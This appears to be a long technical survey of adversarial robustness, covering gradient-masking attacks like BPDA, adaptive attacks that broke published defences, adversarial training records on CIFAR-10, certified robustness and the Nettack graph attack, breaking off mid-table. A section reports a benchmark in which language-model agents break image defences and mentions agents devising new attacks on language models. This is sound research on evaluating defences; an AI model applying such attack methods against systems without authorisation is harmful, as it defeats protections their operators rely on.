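Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". This is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ perturbations needed to fool the network. But the $L_\infty$ perturbation was still only 0.023, or about 6 of the 255 pixel-value steps, which is within the usual budget of 8. The original experiments had suggested near immunity. Distillation also didn't stop transfer, since high-confidence adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network fooled the distilled one too.

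### Three ways to hide a gradient

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples nearby but its gradient does not lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three forms. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. A stochastic gradient varies from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices. A vanishing or exploding gradient is extremely small or large because it is computed through a very long chain of operations.

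They answered shattered gradients with a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a defence first cleans the image with a function $g$, for example by rounding the colours to a few levels, and then passes it to an ordinary classifier $f$. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient of the whole system is zero. But the cleaned image looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can pretend that $g$ does nothing when computing slopes:

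$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x) \Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the image through the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. If a defence step doesn't resemble the identity function, the attacker can replace it with any smooth function that approximates it. The attacker should use the smooth function only to compute the gradient. When the team also used it to compute the output, the attack became far weaker or failed, because it was then attacking a different model. BPDA's gradients are slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more iterations.

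"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked random defences with expectation over transformation, the averaging method also used to make a turtle that classifiers label as a rifle. Defences with long chains of computation sometimes need a change of variables, but sometimes backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is enough.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these techniques on the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The next table shows one defence of each kind, all with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, or about 8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

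| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy its authors reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one before classifying it (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

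"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defence, called an attack that takes more of the random choices into account "computationally impossible". Averaging over random draws was enough to break the defence.

The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Defense-GAN, the partial case, replaces an MNIST digit with the nearest one an image generator can produce. It kept 55% accuracy, although the team showed that even a perfect version would have adversarial examples. Another of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its authors said they had not meant it as a defence. The two remaining papers used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, and the team could not reduce the accuracy either had reported.

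Several defences came with a second version that added adversarial training, but these versions were less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which BPDA cut to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

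The original experiments often contained signs of the problem. In the same thermometer experiments, examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should never do worse. Results are just as suspicious if one large step beats many small ones, random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses, or a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. But the absence of such signs proves little. Durgule compared adversarially trained networks on small pictures of clothing and found that their loss curves and gradient directions during PGD looked much alike, even when their robust accuracies were quite different.

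### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

An adaptive attack targets a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Almost no defence papers reported one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To test whether published defences now held up, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen from leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and reported their results for every one. They broke all thirteen with existing techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model under attack. The inventors of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

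One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs, the top 10% in the strongest version, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly and its local slope doesn't show which direction increases it overall. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ when it was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%.

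Another defence, from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It adds random noise to the input and raises an alarm if the logits change more than they would for an ordinary image. The standard attacks set it off for opposite reasons. PGD pushes the network into abnormally confident errors, which noise then weakens. The Carlini and Wagner attack stops just across the boundary, where a little noise changes the label back. Tramèr's team therefore picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a perturbed image $x'$ with the same logits, by minimising

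$$\| Z(x') - Z(x_t) \|_2^2.$$

The classifier is about as confident on the resulting adversarial image as on a normal one, and its prediction is roughly as stable. The detector had caught 71.4% of adversarial examples in its inventors' tests, but it caught only 17% of these examples. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, though it still flags some ordinary images by mistake.

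Some of the other defences had basic flaws. One took the exponential of its output and then the logarithm, which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing this step broke the defence. Another was so random that it misclassified the same unaltered image 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting an image until the answer was wrong.

Most of the inventors had tried to attack their own defences, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to theirs. They may also have had little incentive to succeed, though this is a guess and not a claim from the paper. Defences for graph neural networks were later published and broken in much the same way.

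### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs no tuning, to catch at least the simpler failures. The RobustBench leaderboard is based on it.

The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

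The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = - \frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{\pi_1} - Z(x)_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the ratio is $-3/6 = -0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so inflated logits of the kind that distillation produces can't hide the gradient. (AutoAttack uses a targeted variant and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.) On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy version of the search left accuracy at 79.67%, while the ratio version cut it to 41.16%.

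The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it still works when they are useless.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and more than 30 for 8. In the most extreme case, an MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that needed far more computation. AutoAttack also gave lower figures than reported for all nine randomised models in a separate test. Most models that relied on adversarial training lost only a few points.

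Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and results for the k-Winners-Take-All defence show why it isn't sufficient. FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, had no effect on the model, and the four together left it with 18.50% accuracy. The adaptive attack left 0.16%, although the two teams may not have tested the same trained copy. Anyone who used only AutoAttack would have concluded that the defence provided some real robustness. AutoAttack also looks only for inputs that get a wrong label, so it doesn't try to evade a detector such as the one in *The Odds are Odd*. And once everyone uses the same test, researchers can tune their defences to pass it, even unintentionally. The RobustBench leaderboard allows for this by listing each defence's lowest known accuracy under any attack next to its AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed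 Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. This was reasonable when automation meant a fixed program. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether language models could do the analysis.

In the benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), as described in an early preprint, an agent receives the source code of a defence, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of them. The defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from research papers and 24 from a self-study course at Google, for which published defences had been rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible. The agent works in four stages: it gets the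 model to run on an image, makes the computation differentiable, tries a single FGSM step and then extends this to many steps.

The final version, which appeared at a conference in July 2025, gives these success rates:

| Attacker | Textbook-style defences broken | Defences in research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

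Since the textbook versions also implement published defences, much of the gap must come from the code. In the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research implementations to run properly as a single function, and made 22 of them differentiable. The 37% also partly measures skill with old software, because no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, an outdated library. The agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have.

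A defence counts as broken here once an attack halves its accuracy, so it may still keep some robustness. Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and a model could have seen them in its training data. The preprint's tests suggest that this made little difference, because giving an agent the published attack did not help it much.

These rates come from mid-2025 models, and later models should do at least as well. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since gone beyond applying known attacks and devised new algorithms for attacking language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. It argues that every new defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated search. The case for testing image defences the same way seems strong, since an agent costs little to run and has no stake in the defence.

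### What a claim of robustness has to show

A failed attack proves little, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a defence works. They first need to state the claim precisely enough for others to refute, for example as 60% accuracy under $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to $8/255$ against an attacker with full access, and to release the code and the trained model.

The adaptive attack has to come after the defence is final. Researchers who change the defence in response need a new attack, much as they need fresh test data after adjusting a model. They should also show that the attack works. With no limit on the perturbation, it must reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker could replace the whole image. Adding more steps should no longer lower accuracy. A defence that only makes adversarial examples slower to find, taking ten seconds instead of one, doesn't count as robust because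 the examples still exist.

When a defence is tested against several attacks, an image should count as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on 50 of 100 images and a second fools it on the other 50. Reported separately, each attack leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image, so the correct accuracy is 0%. A defence that includes adversarial training should also be compared with adversarial training alone. Several of the broken defences that combined it with other methods would have done worse than adversarial training by itself.

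Few defences have met this standard. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. Adversarial training with PGD is the main exception. Its original evaluation had already included all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend, and the attacks that broke other defences in 2018 did not reduce its accuracy below the reported figure.

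## Training on worst-case images: the CIFAR-10 record from 2017 to 2026

Adversarial training runs the attack during training. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

This expression nests the attacker's problem inside the trainer's. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels. If the trainer gets the expression close to zero, then for almost every image, no perturbation within the budget fools the network, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

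### The training loop and its cost

In practice, training alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently is.
3. Replace each image with its attacked version and keep the correct label.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on these attacked images, and adjust the weights by one step.
5. Go on to the next batch. When an image comes round again, attack it afresh, because the weights have changed.

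Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. By Danskin's theorem, this is harmless for smooth functions, because a step that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the maximum loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since networks with ReLU units aren't smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry's team relied instead on the experiment, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

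Running the attack during training takes a lot of computation. Mądry's team used seven PGD steps per CIFAR-10 image, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ten steps are now common, which makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as it would without the attack, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

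Training on one-step FGSM examples would take much less computation, but it failed when the perturbation budget was large. The network learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting and are still trying to prevent it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that had collapsed in half of its runs. None of four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and a small network, ResNet-18, reached an average robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10. Only one method in the comparison did better, and it used several attack steps and several times as much computation.

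Robust networks also have to be larger. When Mądry's team trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered images. A decision boundary that has to stay clear of a whole box around each image must bend more than one that only has to separate the images. For CIFAR-10, the team therefore made a standard network ten times wider.

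That wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. At $8/255$, the adversarially trained version kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its accuracy was 86.0% on adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network of the same design, and 64.2% on those from a second adversarially trained copy. RobustBench now lists the model at 44.04%, less than two points below the twenty-step figure despite years of better attacks. This was a large gain over an ordinary network, which scores zero, but the model still failed on more than half of the test images.

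### A better loss and much more data

The first big improvement came from a new loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's robust error into two parts. One consists of images that the model gets wrong even without an attack, and the other of images that it gets right but that lie too close to a boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

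$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(F(x) \,\|\, F(x+\delta)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term trains the model to label the unaltered image correctly. The second trains it to give the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, whether or not that answer is right. A larger $\beta$ makes the answers more stable but lowers clean accuracy. TRADES reached 53.08% robust accuracy and 84.92% clean accuracy.

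Some of this gain may have come from stopping training early. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls as adversarial training continues. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that stopping ordinary PGD training near this peak matched most of the gains from newer methods. Their model has 53.42% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, though its network is twice as wide as the TRADES one.

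Adding training data made a larger difference. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 photographs from a larger collection, then added them to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The table shows this and other milestones with RobustBench's lowest known robust accuracy for each.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
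|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

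The 2020 paper's results roughly separate the effect of extra data from the effect of network size. Its largest network reached 57.14% without the extra photographs and 65.87% with them, a gain of nearly nine points. With the photographs, increasing the network from about 36 million weights to 267 million added about three points.

The generated images come from models such as diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures. These models are trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, so their output doesn't count as extra data on the leaderboard. The images help even though the generator learns only from data the classifier could also use, because they give the classifier far more varied examples, which are harder to memorise. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

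### How far scaling can go

To find out whether still more data and larger networks would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas of the kind that researchers use for language models. With $N$ weights and $D$ training images, one of them predicts a loss of

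$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ remains however large they get. The team let $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. (The loss here is the TRADES loss, and this $\beta$ is an exponent, unrelated to the weight in that loss.)

The fit implied that $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. The team tested this by training a network with 79 million weights on more images, using the same total computation as the old 267-million-weight model. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger run then set the record of 73.71%.

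The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record model took a little over $10^{21}$. The details of an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude are unreliable, but it gives good reason to think that the 2024 recipe won't reach 90% through scale alone.

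To test whether people would do better, three team members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record model. The people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

Bartoldson's team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same answer as the network. The benchmark therefore counts some correct answers as errors. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and human accuracy is 96.46%.

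The human figures are probably too favourable to people, because the attack searched for perturbations that would fool the network, not the three viewers, and all three viewers belonged to the research team. Still, the study shows that 100% is the wrong target at this perturbation budget, and that a gap of about 17 points remains even on valid images.

### The record in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher robust accuracy for the best catalogued model, 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The model is Bartoldson's record network with an added module called MeanSparse, which suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages. But the 75.28% figure comes from AutoAttack alone. An attack that used BPDA to get gradients past the module reduced robust accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the model second, behind the same network without the module.

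The same thing happened to two other networks with this module:

| Network | Without the module | With it, AutoAttack only | With it, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

RobustBench lists figures separately for CIFAR-100, which has similar small images in 100 classes. Each time, the apparent gain disappeared and the module made the network slightly easier to fool. The record by lowest known accuracy is therefore 73.71%, set in 2024. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard had no model from after 2024.

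One newer result is higher. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces the last layer of Bartoldson's network with one that measures how far an image's features lie from a typical example of each class. Wang reports 76.4% robust accuracy, up from 74.1% for the original network under the same attack settings, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The typical examples depend partly on the other images in the batch, so the same image can get different labels in different batches. They also depend on a discontinuous choice, which masks gradients. Wang acknowledges the masking and tests the defense by attacking smooth substitutes for the model and running a black-box attack on the model itself. These tests are serious, but after MeanSparse it would be unwise to call this the record before other people have attacked it.

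### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robustness papers usually compare a new model with older robust models, so readers seldom see how much clean accuracy the new model loses relative to an ordinary one. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary models. The last column covers only the 90 robust models that could be matched to a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture.

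| Leaderboard | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model (points) | Gap to same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The gap to the best ordinary model combines the accuracy lost to robustness with the accuracy gained from newer designs, so the last column is the fairer measure. The averages also include many weak models from 2019 and 2020. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, only 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, the top ten are still 21.21 points behind.

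Even the comparison by architecture has a weakness, because many of the best robust models trained on millions of generated images and the ordinary networks did not. An ordinary network trained on the same images might be more accurate, and these figures would then understate how much accuracy the best models lost to robust training.

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which robustness unavoidably lowers accuracy. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features, say 10,000, each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

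A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts that mean to −0.03, and the classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

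The paper proves that no clever combination avoids the choice. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

(Here $\delta$ is an error rate.) For $p = 0.95$ and 99% clean accuracy, the limit is 19%.

A shortage of data could also explain the accuracy lost in robust training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, one for each class. With suitable spacing, a single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning a robust one, for a fixed $L_\infty$ budget, requires a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the learning algorithm. This agrees well with the CIFAR-10 record, where extra images helped more than anything else.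 Carmon and colleagues proved that in the same model the additional examples need no labels.

A third result concerns the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with $p$ weights that fits $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each. The labels contain some noise, and the model fits them more closely than the noise would justify. Under fairly broad conditions, its Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can stretch a small change in the input, is then at least about

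$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model needs only about $n$ weights to fit $n$ training examples, but at that size the bound is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072. Lowering the bound to 1 takes about $nd$ weights, or about 150 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The leading robust networks are about that large, but the match may be a coincidence. Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which lowers the requirement. The law also covers only models that have fitted the noise in their labels, and a network trained on hundreds of millions of generated images may never do that.

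All three results leave room for a model that is both accurate and robust on real images. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker's budget is large enough to make every weak feature look exactly like the other class. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured whether this happens in CIFAR-10. The closest two images from different classes differ by 0.21 in $L_\infty$, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. The boxes around images from different classes therefore don't overlap, so some function labels every image correctly under any attack within the budget. The measurement doesn't show that training can find such a function, or that the function would also work on new images, but it suggests that the tradeoff comes from the training methods rather than the data.

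Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that much of the conflict between robustness and accuracy arises because the usual objective requires a model to give the same answer everywhere within the perturbation budget, even where the true class probabilities change. They propose a measure of robust error without this requirement.

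The record is perhaps the best evidence against a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. From 2018 to 2024, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points while robust accuracy rose by almost 30. For a given network and dataset, a larger $\beta$ in TRADES still increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy. But more data and better training have improved both, and nobody has shown a limit to this improvement.

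### Randomised smoothing: a proof instead of a test

A better attack could still lower any of these robust accuracies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to prove that no attack within a certain $L_2$ distance can succeed. The method turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common label.

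Suppose $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p_A$ of all noisy copies. When an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one. The share can therefore fall only so far. In the worst case, $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the winning label keeps a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

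where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. As long as this stays above one half, the label wins the vote. The label is therefore safe against every perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58, which exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. A perturbation of 0.5 could reduce the winning label's share to 63% at worst.

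The proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of $f$, so it works for networks of any size. But certifying an image takes a lot of computation, because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly. Cohen's team ran $f$ on 100,000 noisy copies of each image to get a lower limit for $p_A$ that is correct with 99.9% probability. Even if $f$ gives every copy the same label, that limit is about 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8 times $\sigma$.

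More noise allows a larger certified radius but obscures the object. On ImageNet, raising the noise level $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1 reduced the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the team could certify the correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

Removing the noise before classifying raised these figures greatly. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at the same radius. On CIFAR-10, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model itself as the classifier and certified over 70% at a radius of 0.5. The top entry for that radius in Bunzel's table has 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. That entry also uses MeanSparse, so a better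 attack may well lower its accuracy, while the certified figure can only rise.

Smoothing is much weaker for $L_\infty$ budgets. To cover the $8/255$ budget on CIFAR-10, an $L_2$ certificate would have to reach a radius of 1.74. The usual alternative, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the interval the attacker can reach and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a - b$ and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the attacker cannot change the label. The intervals grow quickly because the method ignores that units in the same layer depend on the same pixels, so it cannot certify most networks unless training has kept the intervals small.

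Certification lowers clean accuracy, which is only 44.73% for the certified network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2020. That network is provably robust on 32.24% of test images and classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) raised certified accuracy to about 35% and clean accuracy to 53% by mixing a loss computed from an attack, which never exceeds the true worst case, with one computed from intervals, which never falls below it. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) replace the attack loss with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. They report further gains on several benchmarks. But a robust accuracy of 73.71%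 that rests on failed attacks is still about twice the highest accuracy proved for the same budget by 2023.

### Robustness to one norm

A certificate or a training run covers only the perturbations it was built for. For example, a network trained at $8/255$ in $L_\infty$ has trained only on changes of at most 8 of the 255 steps in each colour value, but an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by 127 steps.

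It is also hard to test whether protection carries over to other norms. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to attack their $L_\infty$-trained MNIST network with $L_2$ perturbations and found that it kept good accuracy even at a length of 4.5. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues used a wider set of attacks and found the same network highly vulnerable to small $L_2$ changes and to changes in a few pixels. PGD follows the network's gradients, which were apparently a poor guide outside the norm used in training.

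In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), models trained against several norms at once were less robust to each norm than models trained against that norm alone. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends at least testing under several norms, since a model that ranks well on an $L_\infty$ leaderboard can still fail under the others.

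## Nettack: flipping one node's label by changing a few links

The attacks on images mostly follow the slope of the loss. One can also compute a slope for each link in a graph by pretending that links can have fractional strengths. Zügner and colleagues compared these slopes with the actual change in the loss after flipping each link. The slopes often approximated the actual change poorly, and some had the wrong sign. Their attack, Nettack, therefore uses a simplified model to compute the effect of making each change in full.

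Nettack is designed to change the label of a single node, the target. The attacker controls certain nodes, and every change must involve at least one of them. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target itself and can, for example, add citations to a paper. In an indirect attack, also called an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, such as a few of the target's neighbours, and alters their words or links, including links to the target. Indirect attacks are possible because a two-layer GCN combines the features of all nodes within two links of the target.

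The attack also has to work on a model newly trained on the altered graph. Checking this by retraining would take one run for every candidate change, and a direct attack on a graph of 2,810 papers has 2,809 candidates for the first link alone.

### A linear surrogate

Zügner's team avoided the retraining by attacking a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between its layers. The two weight matrices then multiply into a single matrix $W$:

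$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,(\hat{A} X W^{(1)})\,W^{(2)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right).$$

$\hat{A}^2 X$ contains each node's features averaged over everything within two links, and $W$ is an ordinary linear classifier that acts on these averages. The team trained $W$ once, on the original graph, and then kept it fixed. If the target $t$ has the label $c_{\text{old}}$, the attacker wants to maximise

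$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{t,c} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{t,c_{\text{old}}}.$$

This is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the old class, so the surrogate misclassifies the target when the difference is positive. The softmax can be left out because it shifts the log-probabilities of all classes by the same amount, which doesn't change the difference.

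Nettack deliberately simplifies the GCN to a linear model, whereas for images, near-linearity was a hypothesis about why deep networks are fragile. Only an experiment can show whether changes computed on the linear model also fool a real GCN.

### One added link, worked by hand

Suppose every paper is about either neural networks or theory, and only two words matter. The word "neuron" scores one point for neural networks, and "theorem" scores one point for theory. The target paper contains both words and has a single link, to paper P, which contains only "neuron". Elsewhere in the graph, papers Q and R are linked to each other, and both contain only "theorem". The attacker adds a link between the target and Q.

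| Paper | Words | Weight in the target's average before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "neuron", "theorem" | 0.500 | 0.389 |
| P | "neuron" | 0.500 | 0.340 |
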